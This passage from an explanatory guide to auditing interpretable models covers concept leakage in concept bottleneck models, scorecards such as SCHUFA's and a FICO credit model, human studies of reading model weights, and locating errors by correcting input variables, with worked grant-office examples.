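The most demanding test requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model. Before retraining, the auditor randomly reassigns the concept labels, so a picture of a bicycle might get the labels of a picture of a whale. The labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but are no longer related to the pictures. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance.

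*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports this test on photographs of a hundred kinds of object, where chance is 1%. With meaningless concepts, a hard model scored 1%, but a label-free model scored 65%, almost as much as with the real labels. Anyone who read the label-free model's displayed concepts as its reasons would therefore have been badly misled.

The test requires retraining the model, so it checks the design and training method rather than the model the company uses. A design that passes may still leak when trained on real labels. In particular, the test can't detect a model that recognises a bird's species and fills in the attributes from that, because shuffling breaks the link between species and labels that it relies on.

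### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew and colleagues combined several of these methods in their October 2026 audit of the 11,788 bird photographs in CUB.

They first compared the shared labels with the workers' labels for individual photographs. The two agree 82% of the time, and only 84% of the time when just the workers' most confident judgements count. The labels differ partly because some attributes are hidden in the photograph, such as legs behind a branch. Other attributes vary within a species, for instance between males and females, but the shared labels record only what the majority look like. The workers also made mistakes.

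A model that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore match the shared labels about 82% of the time. The two published designs in the audit matched them about 95% of the time, so they must have filled in attributes typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

The researchers next tested how well the attributes alone predict the species by giving three kinds of classifier only the workers' labels for each photograph. The best identified the species 37.5% of the time, while published models often exceed 70%. An image model could exceed 37.5% using only the named attributes, because the workers' labels contain errors and the model can detect shades of yellow that a yes/no label can't express. But the gap is too large to attribute to the named attributes without further evidence.

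How much surplus accuracy a model has depends on the choice of reference values. Kalampalikis and colleagues report that the shared labels support 100% accuracy on the same collection, since each species has its own list, so no model of these birds can have a surplus by that standard. Measured against the workers' labels, a model with 70% accuracy has a surplus of more than 30 points.

Saralajew and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the species from the displayed scores. They tested two designs, each trained once with the shared labels and once with the workers' labels for individual photographs.

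| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on displayed scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Shared | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Standard | Shared | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Individual | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Standard | Individual | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

With individual labels, the concept embedding model was 15 points more accurate than the probe. The missing information was in the hidden lists of numbers. The same kind of probe reached 68.6% when it received those lists, so a weak probe can't explain the gap. The standard model's gaps were much smaller and may partly reflect differences in how the researchers trained the model and the probe.

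Probes on the displayed scores still did far better than 37.5%, so the scores contained information about the species that the annotated attributes did not. To find its source, the researchers limited how much of the picture each concept score could use. They trained these models on the concepts alone, with shared labels, and used probes to measure what information the scores contained.

| Area available to a concept score | Species accuracy of the probe | Concept accuracy |
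|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 72% | 95.8% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

The pictures measured 224 by 224 pixels, so a patch of 33 by 33 might contain a beak but not the whole bird. Restricting the scores to such patches cut species accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to the accuracy achievable from the workers' labels. Some of the drop may have occurred because small patches also make some attributes harder to recognise. But concept accuracy fell by only about five points, so most of the lost information probably came from the rest of the picture.

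Training the 33-pixel model on the species as well as the concepts raised species accuracy again, from 43% to 55%, because the concept scores carried more information about the species. They also described the bird less accurately, with concept accuracy falling from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Parisini and colleagues say that hard models can't leak, by definition, if developers train the two stages separately and round the concepts in between. But in the audit, when the model received the whole picture and was trained on concepts alone, a probe on the rounded values identified the species of 72.6% of the birds. The claim and the result are compatible if leakage means information beyond the training labels, because the shared labels already identify the species. An auditor who wants to know whether the model detected a yellow wing has to compare its output with the individual photograph.

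These percentages come from one collection of bird images with error-prone labels. Limiting the network's view may have had other effects, so the drop from 72% to 43% doesn't measure exactly how much information came from outside the patches. Even the 33-pixel model's predictions about wings and tails often relied on the bird's head, so limiting the view did not ensure that predictions about a part were based on that part.

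### The case for allowing leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a fault to remove. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing it makes models impractical, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a model that has no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the decision stage gets the missing information in some other way.

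*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) partly agrees. It considers leakage about the task potentially useful if well controlled, but leakage between concepts always undesirable.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The representation of each concept must divide into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. With R for all the residuals together, the conditions are:

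- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain everything in the input that helps to predict the label and that the concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What a concept contributes to the label is in the part that a correction changes. The subscript −i means all the other concepts.

The second condition is hard to optimise directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the error on the label when every concept has its true value, and argues that networks then tend to learn the localised solution because it is simpler.

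The gain in accuracy can be large. In an experiment with only 22 of the 112 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3%. The hybrid model's concept scores were about as accurate as the other model's, and it also responded well to corrections.

The hybrid model even seemed to use the named concepts much as the other model did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two lists shared 4.3 inputs, compared with 4.5 for two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting values. Without the additional training term, the overlap was 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that complaints about lost interpretability cannot be disproved unless critics define "interpretability", and that even a partial explanation is useful.

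This is a good answer to the claim that leakage always ruins a model, but a less convincing defence in an audit. An auditor does have a testable definition, which is that the result depends only on the recorded variables, and the hybrid model doesn't meet it. The model can fail this test even when the top-five lists are similar, because hundreds of smaller weights can together outweigh five large ones.

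Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that if the concepts are incomplete, they can't fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage. The 22 concepts don't capture everything that distinguishes a bird's species, but an auditor can use them to recompute every answer the model without leakage gives, including the wrong ones. With the hybrid model, the auditor can't tell whether the additional 26 points come from the shape of the beak or the background of the photograph.

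Parisini and colleagues give an example where this could be dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover, so the model may learn to encode clues about spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the tumour's grade.

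Leakage doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. Skirzyński and colleagues tested their robot classifiers with a list of concepts that didn't describe the feet of 40% of the test robots. Before any corrections, a standard model classified 77.6% of all robots correctly. A concept embedding model reached 85.8%, but another design that uses information beyond the concepts reached only 74.0%.

If a developer insists on using additional information, an auditor should at least ask for a side channel that is separate and easy to switch off. Kalampalikis and colleagues built one for their clothing classifier. They switched it off at random during training so that the model would rely on the concepts where it could. Accuracy was 92% with the side channel and 57% without it. They also calculate what share of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts:

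CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_s)

where φ_c and φ_s measure the importance of the concepts and the side channel. They require a value above 0.5, which is a low bar for an audit because almost half of the predictive power could still come from unnamed information. The switch is more useful to an auditor than the average, since it allows a check of each case. If the result stays the same with the side channel off, the named concepts are enough to produce it. If the result changes, a person should review the case.

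The grant office can't rely on the argument from incomplete variables, because its policy makes eligibility depend on only three facts. If any other information changes a decision, the office is breaking its own policy, even if that information is a better sign of hardship. An office that wants to consider unpaid electricity bills can change the policy and add a fourth variable. The table grows from eight rows to sixteen, and an auditor can still read all of them.

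## Reading the rule that turns variables into decisions

Every yes/no variable the grant office adds doubles the number of cases its rule has to cover. With k variables there are 2ᵏ cases: 8 for three variables, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. A computer can check a million cases in seconds, but that is too many for a person to read. The 112 attributes commonly used with the CUB bird photographs have about 5 × 10³³ combinations. Checking them all at a billion per second would take roughly twelve million times the age of the universe.

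Long before that point, the auditor has to stop reading cases and start reading the structure of the rule.

### Points, curves, paths and searches

A scorecard gives points for each variable and adds them up. Because the points for one variable don't depend on the others, the auditor can read it line by line, and 112 yes/no variables need only 112 numbers and a pass mark. An additive model does the same for variables with many possible values, such as income, using a curve for each variable that shows how many points each value earns. The auditor looks for curves that slope the wrong way. Even these forms can get too long to read. A scorecard with separate weights for each of the 200 bird species in CUB would have 22,400 numbers.

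A decision tree checks one variable at a time, and each answer determines which variable comes next. As a tree, the grant rule has four paths:

- Income not low: refuse.
- Low income, rent arrears: approve.
- Low income, no arrears, dependent child: approve.
- Low income, no arrears, no child: refuse.

Every applicant follows exactly one path, so the auditor can sort the paths by how many applicants took them and read the most common ones first. But a tree with 20 levels can have a million paths, which makes it no easier to read than the full table.

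An auditor can answer some questions without reading the whole rule. For example, the grant policy implies that a lower income should never reduce the chance of approval, and an auditor can search for cases that break this requirement. In the grant table, four pairs of rows differ only in the answer for low income. Changing that answer from "no" to "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal, so the rule meets the requirement.

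Now suppose the office switches to a scorecard that gives 30 points for a monthly income under €1,500 and none for a higher one. The developer has stored incomes of zero as "not stated", which earns no points. Someone reading the scorecard could easily miss the line "not stated: 0". A program that takes logged cases, lowers the income step by step and reruns the decision stage would find that an applicant loses 30 points when their income falls from €200 to zero.

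A search can only find violations of requirements that someone has written down, and how much it can prove depends on the rule. In an additive model, checking the income curve is enough. In a tree, a program can compare every path to approval with every path to refusal and look for a case that could move from refusal to approval just by losing income. A tree with 1,000 paths has at most 250,000 such pairs. If the decision stage is a neural network, the auditor can usually only sample cases, and so may miss rare violations.

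### A credit model with readable subscales

A developer can also build the rule so that it can't break the requirement. Chen, Lin and colleagues did this in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), after presenting a first version in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). They built the model for a competition in explainable machine learning run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The data covered about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. The model uses 23 variables from their credit files to predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

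The model sorts the 23 variables into ten subscales of one to four related variables each. For example, three variables about the length of a person's credit history form one subscale. Each subscale k produces its own probability of default, rₖ, and a second layer combines the ten probabilities into a final one:

rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σₚ fₚ(xₚ))

r = σ(b + Σₖ αₖ · rₖ)

Here fₚ is the points curve for variable p, b and bₖ are constants, αₖ is the weight of subscale k, and σ turns any number into a probability. The subscales are intermediate variables, so an auditor who finds a surprising result can first see which of the ten caused it and then examine only that one.

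One of the 23 variables is an external risk estimate, for which a higher value means a safer borrower. Its curve has five steps:

| External risk estimate | Risk points |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The model starts at −1.094 and adds points for each threshold the borrower fails to reach: 0.768 for being below 81, another 0.595 for being below 76, and so on. Training constrains these points to be non-negative, so a worse estimate can never lower the risk. The subscale weights αₖ can't be negative either, so the same is true of the final result. An auditor can confirm this by checking the signs of the numbers. Missing values aren't covered by this guarantee because their points can have either sign, so the auditor should check whether a missing value could make a borrower look safer than a bad value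 would.

These restrictions did not reduce accuracy. On borrowers left out of its training data, the model was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a neural network of similar form and 73.2% for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A plain additive model without subscales reached 73.6%, so the subscales made the rule easier to read without measurably changing its accuracy. The result seems to hold for newer methods and other subjects. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that a transparent model matched both tuned tree ensembles and large pretrained models for tables. The high accuracy reported in earlier work on the same health surveys came from two variables that reflect a diagnosis already made.

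### Reading SCHUFA's points

SCHUFA's twelve-criterion score is a plain scorecard that took effect on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The table applies nine of the criteria, with SCHUFA's published points, to a hypothetical tenant who moved eight months ago.

| Criterion | Possible points | Tenant's record | Points | Below maximum |
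|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | none | 264 | 0 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0 to 117 | one | 82 | 35 |
| Inquiries outside banking, past 12 months | 0 to 99 | two | 71 | 28 |
| Age of current address | 0 to 94 | eight months | 6 | 88 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | no card | 24 | 57 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | four years | 23 | 46 |
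| Property loan or guarantee | 0 to 55 | none | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | 0 to 38 | done | 38 | 0 |
| Instalment loan status | 0 to 19 | no loan | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 100 to 836 | | 517 | 319 |

The other three criteria cover recent instalment loans, the longest remaining loan term and the newest credit line. Expatica lists maximums of 66 and 61 points for the first two, and Miller's *SCHUFA 2026 update* lists 36 for the credit line. These bring the maximum total to 999, which matches the top of SCHUFA's scale.

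Nine criteria can combine in hundreds of thousands of ways, but their points fit on one page, so a reader can check quite a lot with simple addition. SCHUFA says it has halved the weight of inquiries from 40% in its old score for banks to around 20%. The two inquiry criteria are worth up to 216 of 999 points, or 22%, so the claim is about right. Readers can also use the table to make comparisons that SCHUFA doesn't advertise. Someone who moves house after 20 years at the same address loses 94 points, not much less than the 112 SCHUFA deducts for a payment default settled two years ago.

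A reader should also look for what the rule leaves out. One man who complained to a German advice centre had more than €300,000 in cash and no debts, and vzbv reports that he felt harmed by his score of 695. None of the twelve criteria covers savings or income, so his money could not have earned him any points.

Not every lender uses the published rule. According to SCHUFA, only about a quarter of the companies that bought its older industry scores have switched to the new one so far, and the rest have until the end of 2028. An auditor explaining a particular refusal therefore first has to ask the lender which score it used.

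### How to compute the main reasons for a result

American law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. With a scorecard, the lender can find them by comparing the applicant's points for each variable with a standard and listing the largest shortfalls. If the standard is the maximum score for each variable, the tenant's four main reasons are the age of her address (88 points short), having no credit card (57), having no property loan (55) and the age of her oldest bank contract (46).

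But few people get the maximum for everything, so a lender might use the average among accepted applicants instead. Suppose those applicants average 45 points for their address, 105 for account and card inquiries, 90 for other inquiries, 40 for their oldest bank contract, 35 for credit cards and 12 for property loans, and about as many points as the tenant for everything else. Her largest shortfalls are now her address (39), account and card inquiries (23), other inquiries (19) and her oldest bank contract (17). Two reasons she can act on have replaced the missing credit card and property loan. Both lists are correct, but an auditor can't check either without knowing the standard used, so the lender should record it along with the reasons.

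Chen and colleagues compute reasons without such a standard. They multiply each subscale's probability by its weight, take the two subscales with the largest results, and pick the two conditions that contribute most within each. Their example is a borrower with a 95.2% risk of default, whose largest results are for past delinquency (1.973) and length of credit history (1.947). The four reasons are a recent delinquency on the public record, a share of accounts never in delinquency of 95% or less, an average account age of 48 months or less, and an average account age of 69 months or less. The fourth reason is redundant, because any average age of 48 months or less is also 69 months or less.

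The method could also list a subscale among the main reasons for a decision when the borrower's score on it is ordinary. For example, if a subscale has a weight of 2 and nearly everyone scores between 0.8 and 0.9 on it, it contributes at least 1.6 for nearly everyone. Subtracting each subscale's average contribution would prevent this.

### Variables that move together

Each line of a scorecard shows what happens when one variable changes and the others stay the same, but in real life several often change at once. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card. Someone who gets a first card receives no points for it in the first six months, then 14, and 23 after a year, which is still one fewer than before. SCHUFA says that someone without a card poses no credit risk, while the bank first has to see how a new cardholder behaves.

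A new card lowers the score by 24 points on the credit card line, but that line alone doesn't give the total change, because the card also affects other lines. It counts as one inquiry or new contract, so someone with no others that year gets 82 points instead of 117. SCHUFA also treats credit cards as bank contracts, so a person who has never had one goes from 18 points to zero on that criterion. This person loses 24 + 35 + 18 = 77 points in total. If the bank's identity check is the first that SCHUFA knows of, it adds 38 points, which leaves a net loss of 39.

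The problem is worse when a computer chose the weights by fitting them to past cases. Suppose the grant office adds a variable for "warning letter from the landlord", and the past applicants with such a letter were exactly those in arrears. The following scorecards would then give identical results for all past cases.

| Scorecard | Points for arrears | Points for letter | Both | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
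| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 10 | −4 | 6 | −4 |

The past data don't determine how the points should be divided, so a reader can't conclude from scorecard C that the office penalises people for receiving warning letters. The choice matters only when someone has a letter but no arrears, perhaps because the landlord made a mistake. Each scorecard would give that applicant a different result.

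This happens in real models. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain a network's answer "bedroom" with a weighted sum of 37 visual concepts. A bed adds 4.2 points, sky adds 1.3 and a ceiling only 0.2. Sky seems an unlikely sign of a bedroom, but it may be visible through the windows in many of the photographs.

An auditor should therefore find out which variables usually occur together and read their weights as a group. The credit model's subscales make this easier because they already group related variables. The ban on negative points prevents results like scorecard C. For the grant office, the auditor could also create files in which only one of the two variables is present and check whether the result makes sense.

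### Do readers find the faults?

The case for readable rules rests partly on the assumption that people who can read a rule will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up dollar amounts, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some saw these weights, and others saw only the model's prediction. The model used either two variables or eight, but its predictions for the test apartments were almost always the same, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

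In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-variable model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, though they would have been more accurate if they had. The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

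The other two experiments suggest that this happened because the weights distracted people from looking at the apartment. When 1,000 new participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, showing them the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the last experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model, but with it, the weights made no significant difference.

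A more recent experiment also found no clear benefit. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people made predictions with a model's help. The average error was 108.75 for those who could see how the model worked and 115.90 for those who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The experiment measured average accuracy, not whether people notice large mistakes, so it doesn't test the finding about the three bathrooms.

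All these participants were using a model to make predictions, which is different from auditing one. The researchers themselves read the apartment model's weights, saw that it would overvalue additional bathrooms, and invented an apartment to exploit this. They noted that a black-box model would have made this harder. So readable rules can help people find faults, at least if those people are experts who are looking for them. The rules seem to help much less when someone has a case to decide and the weights are on the same screen.

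### How many variables people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how people cope with longer lists of concepts. They showed 125 online participants photographs of rooms and other places and asked them to mark which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present. A program added up the weights of the marked concepts to predict which of four answers the network had given. A comparison group saw ten example images for each answer instead of concepts.

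| Concepts listed | Present concepts that people marked | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| None (example images) | | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers chose only photographs for which marking every concept correctly would produce the network's answer, so the concept groups could have scored 100%. These groups missed more than a third of the answers because they misjudged what was in the photographs. They also hurried through longer lists, spending about 2.2 seconds per concept on lists of 8 and 1.4 seconds on lists of 32.

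Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing no more than 32 concepts, largely because of people's preferences. When told how accurate each length was, 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Their performance suggests a lower limit, since most of the decline in recognition had already happened by 16 concepts. The participants had little experience with machine learning, and trained reviewers might do better. But the 112 bird attributes are far more than people in this study could use, and there is also evidence that the attributes' scores can contain hidden information.

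### Instructions for reviewers

About eight variables on a screen seems a sensible target for an audit, and 16 a reasonable maximum. These figures are a judgement based on one study of photographs, so an auditor should test them on a few real files. A rule with more variables can group them into subscales, as the credit model does, so that reviewers see ten groups first and open one at a time.

The apartment experiments also suggest how to order the review. Reviewers should write down their own answer before they see the system's, as they do when establishing reference values. A program should mark cases with unusual combinations of values, such as those that occur in fewer than 1% of logged applications, because a rule fitted to ordinary cases is most likely to fail on them. The weights can stay hidden until a reviewer asks for them.

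Reviewers also need a more specific task than deciding whether the rule looks reasonable. The auditor can give them a requirement, such as the one about income, and ask them to find a case where the rule violates it. To test how well they find faults, the auditor can plant ten in a copy of the rule, for example by swapping two income bands or reversing a sign. If the reviewers find only four, their failure to find any fault in the real rule is weak evidence that it has none.

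## Locating errors by correcting the variables

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the grant office's decisions and find that 120 are wrong. They can't tell from that number alone whether to repair the reading stage or the rule. Counting the misread variables isn't enough either, since many misreadings leave the decision unchanged.

An auditor who can rerun the decision stage can find out by experiment:

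1. For a random sample of cases, reviewers establish the true value of each variable and the correct decision.
2. The auditor counts the wrong decisions that follow from the recorded values.
3. The auditor replaces the recorded values with the true ones, reruns the decision stage and changes nothing else.
4. The auditor counts again. The drop is the reading stage's share of the errors. What remains comes from the rule or from facts that no variable records.

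Reviewers have to work out the correct decision from the policy and the file. If they instead ran the true values through the office's own table, no errors could remain in step 4, even if the table was wrong.

### From 120 wrong decisions to 45

In this example, the office has extended its policy to low-income applicants who care for a disabled relative, but nobody has updated the software. Correcting all three variables cuts wrong decisions from 120 to 45, so the reading stage accounts for 75 of the 120.

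The remaining 45 applicants all have the same true values: low income, no arrears and no child. Suppose 300 applicants in the sample have those values and the office is right to refuse the other 255. No rule that uses only these three variables can decide all 300 correctly, so a variable is missing. If instead the office should have approved all 300, it could have fixed the problem by changing one row of its table.

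The next table lists every case in which a misreading or the missing variable matters. The values are in the order low income, rent arrears, dependent child.

| Cases | True values | Recorded values | Original decision | After full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | yes, yes, no | yes, no, no | wrong | right |
| 10 | yes, yes, no | no, yes, no | wrong | right |
| 20 | yes, yes, no | no, no, no | wrong | right |
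| 12 | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, no | wrong | right |
| 8 | yes, no, yes | yes, no, no | wrong | right |
| 40 (carers) | yes, no, no | yes, no, no | wrong | wrong |
| 5 (carers) | yes, no, no | yes, yes, no | right | wrong |
| 5 | no, yes, no | yes, no, no | right | right |
| 870 | various | various | right | right |

Full correction repairs 80 decisions and spoils five, which gives the net change of 75. The five spoiled decisions involve carers whom the system wrongly recorded as being in arrears, so they originally got the grant they deserved for a false reason. An auditor should list both the repaired and the spoiled decisions, because the spoiled ones point to a second fault that the first one masked.

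### Correcting one variable at a time

To find out which variable to repair first, the auditor can correct each one separately and then in combination.

| Variables corrected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Income | 110 |
| Arrears | 88 |
| Child | 100 |
| Income and arrears | 53 |
| Income and child | 90 |
| Arrears and child | 80 |
| All three | 45 |

Correcting the variables one at a time removes 10, 32 and 20 errors, which adds up to 62, not 75. In 20 cases the system misread both income and arrears, and neither correction helps without the other. In 12 cases it missed both the arrears and the child, and either correction is enough, so the sum counts those cases twice.

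The order matters for the same reason. If the auditor corrects arrears after income but before the child, errors fall from 110 to 53, so arrears seem to account for 57. They seem to account for 45 if corrected last, and only 20 if corrected after the child but before income. Averaging over all six possible orders, as SHAP does, gives 38.5 for arrears, 22.5 for income and 14 for the child, which do add up to 75. But the average can mislead an office that plans to repair only one variable, because better income readings alone would prevent 10 errors, not 22.5. The full table is more useful, and with three variables it takes only eight runs.

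### Fixing the stages of a caption writer

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to a system that captions photographs. The system's first component lists words that seem to fit the picture. A language model, which has no access to the picture, turns them into 500 possible captions, and a third component picks the best one. Online workers corrected the output of one component at a time, any later components ran on the corrected output, and other workers judged the new captions.

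| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Caption picker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The caption picker was the best place to start, although the designers had expected it to be the word detector. The trial used 1,000 photographs, and correcting all the components cost $1,850, far less than rebuilding the wrong one would have.

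Some corrections made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and wrote about a person instead. Correcting only the objects in the word lists raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, 1.1 points more than correcting both objects and activities. That difference could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues also found a plausible cause in the language model, which turned correct activities into phrases such as "a woman holding an office".

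### The first experiments with concept bottleneck models

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested whether an expert's corrections could improve a model's answers, not whether they could locate faults. Their X-ray model graded arthritis from 0 to 3, with a typical error (root mean squared error) of just over 0.4. Supplying the true values of only two of the ten concepts reduced the error to about 0.3.

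For the birds, they corrected related attributes in groups, since a person who can see the wing's colour can answer every yes/no question about it. They left out attributes hidden in the photograph. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups, partly because they chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird in question.

In both experiments, a computer looked up the true values, so nobody had to judge an image. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the experiment treated experts as making no mistakes and all birds of a species as looking alike. The X-ray values mostly came from a single radiologist, which suggests that a radiologist and the model together might do better than either alone. Koh and colleagues say that proving this would take more careful studies with people.

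They trained some decision stages on true concept values and others on the reading stage's predictions. Those trained on true values did slightly worse on the X-rays before any correction, but better when all ten concepts were correct. A decision stage trained on predictions can adapt to the reading stage's systematic mistakes, so true values differ from the inputs it learned from. An auditor who corrects every variable might therefore blame the decision stage for errors that never occur in normal use. Retraining the decision stage on true values and repeating the test would show how much of the remaining error has this cause.

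A model's accuracy before correction did not reliably predict how much corrections would help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the X-ray model's three-layer decision stage with a simple weighted sum, accuracy stayed about the same but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. In another model, they gave the concepts so little weight in training that its units no longer matched their named concepts well, and supplying the true concept values slightly increased its error.

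### What number to write in

Correcting a grant variable is easy, because the decision stage takes "yes" or "no" as input. The bird model's decision stage takes a raw score, which can be any number. A standard formula turns the score into a probability, so that 0 means 50% and 3 means about 95%, but no finite score means exactly 100%. To correct an attribute to "yes", Koh and colleagues therefore set its unit to the 95th percentile of the scores it produced on the training images (3, for example), and for "no" they used the 5th percentile (−4, for example).

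Using a percentile keeps the new value within the unit's usual range, but the choice of percentile is arbitrary. If only 2% of the birds have an attribute, the 95th percentile would normally be the score of a bird without it, so correcting the attribute to "yes" would record "no". An auditor should convert both numbers back into probabilities before using them.

Koh and colleagues also built a version whose decision stage receives probabilities, so a correction can set a value to 0 or 1. Corrections worked better in this version, but the share of birds misidentified before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Almudévar and colleagues object that the percentile method ignores how a unit's scores are distributed among birds that have the attribute. In their tests, correcting many concepts in standard models sometimes increased the error, which they attribute to leakage.

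### When a true value makes the result worse

People who use a model with 112 concepts will rarely check them all. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied what happens when someone corrects a few values and leaves the others wrong. For a set S of corrected concepts, they define intervention harm as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

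where R(S) is the model's average loss, a measure of its error, after the concepts in S receive their true values, and R(∅) is the loss with no corrections. The correction is harmful if η(S) is above zero. They call the harm partial if some concepts remain uncorrected and endpoint harm if none do.

If the loss is the number of wrong decisions, correcting only arrears at the grant office changes the loss by 88 − 120 = −32. The correction is safe by this definition, but it makes ten correct decisions wrong. An auditor should therefore count the decisions a correction makes wrong, as well as measuring the average change in loss.

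Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the residual information makes up for what the concepts lack and each concept's contribution stays in the part that a correction changes. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can meet the second condition exactly and the first arbitrarily closely, while correcting concepts to their true values still increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount.

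The trick behind the proof also works for a grant. Suppose the office pays €100 for rent arrears and €1,000 for caring for a relative, but records only arrears. A hidden unit stores whether the recorded answer on arrears matches the true answer on caring. The decision stage can then compute whether an applicant is a carer from the unit and the recorded answer.

Suppose a carer is in arrears, but the system records "no" for arrears. The hidden unit stores "different", the decision stage correctly infers that she is a carer, and she gets €1,000, which is €100 too little. A clerk then corrects arrears to "yes", but the hidden unit still stores "different". The decision stage now infers that she is not a carer and pays her €100, which is €1,000 too little. In general, the second error can be larger than the first by any amount.

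The theorem shows that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. Espinosa Zarlenga had already accepted that no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee that corrections help, and the proof makes this limit precise. Whether corrections help also depends on how the decision stage uses the representations.

### How often it happens

Verghese and colleagues then measured the harm in hybrid models, which pass unnamed units to the decision stage along with the concepts. They first used artificial data with two to 15 hidden concepts and only five named ones, few enough to check all 32 combinations of corrections and all 120 orders. With ordinary training, 84% of the orders included a harmful step. Harmful orders became more common as the hidden concepts mattered more to the right answer.

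The bird-photograph experiment used 80 different sets of 50 concepts, with three models trained on each. Fifty concepts have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of corrections, so the experiment sampled 512 orders in which to correct them. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term added, which penalises errors that remain when every concept is correct, correcting them all lowered the average loss by 0.0019. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through a point where the loss was higher than with no corrections.

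Their remedy is a second training term:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))

Here ℓ(S) is the loss on one example with the concepts in S corrected, and i is a concept outside S. The training procedure picks S at random, corrects i as well, and penalises the model only if the loss rises. The penalty can adjust the decision stage and the unnamed units but not the concept predictions, so training can't reduce the penalty by changing those predictions.

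With both terms, the share of harmful orders fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average largest partial harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy was about 78% in all three versions, but the concept predictions were slightly less accurate than with ordinary training.

The harm was usually small, since an order counts as harmful even if the loss rises only slightly at one point. But about half of the orders remained harmful after training designed to prevent this. Verghese and colleagues also corrected concepts in random order, while real reviewers choose which ones to check. Some of the half-corrected combinations may not occur in any real bird, which could make the harm look more common than it would be in practice.

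### What a reviewer should do about it

Correcting only some of the variables can make a right decision wrong, even without a hidden unit. In the grant example, five applicants have rent arrears and an income above the limit. The system misread both facts but correctly refused all five. If a clerk corrects only the arrears, the table wrongly approves them.

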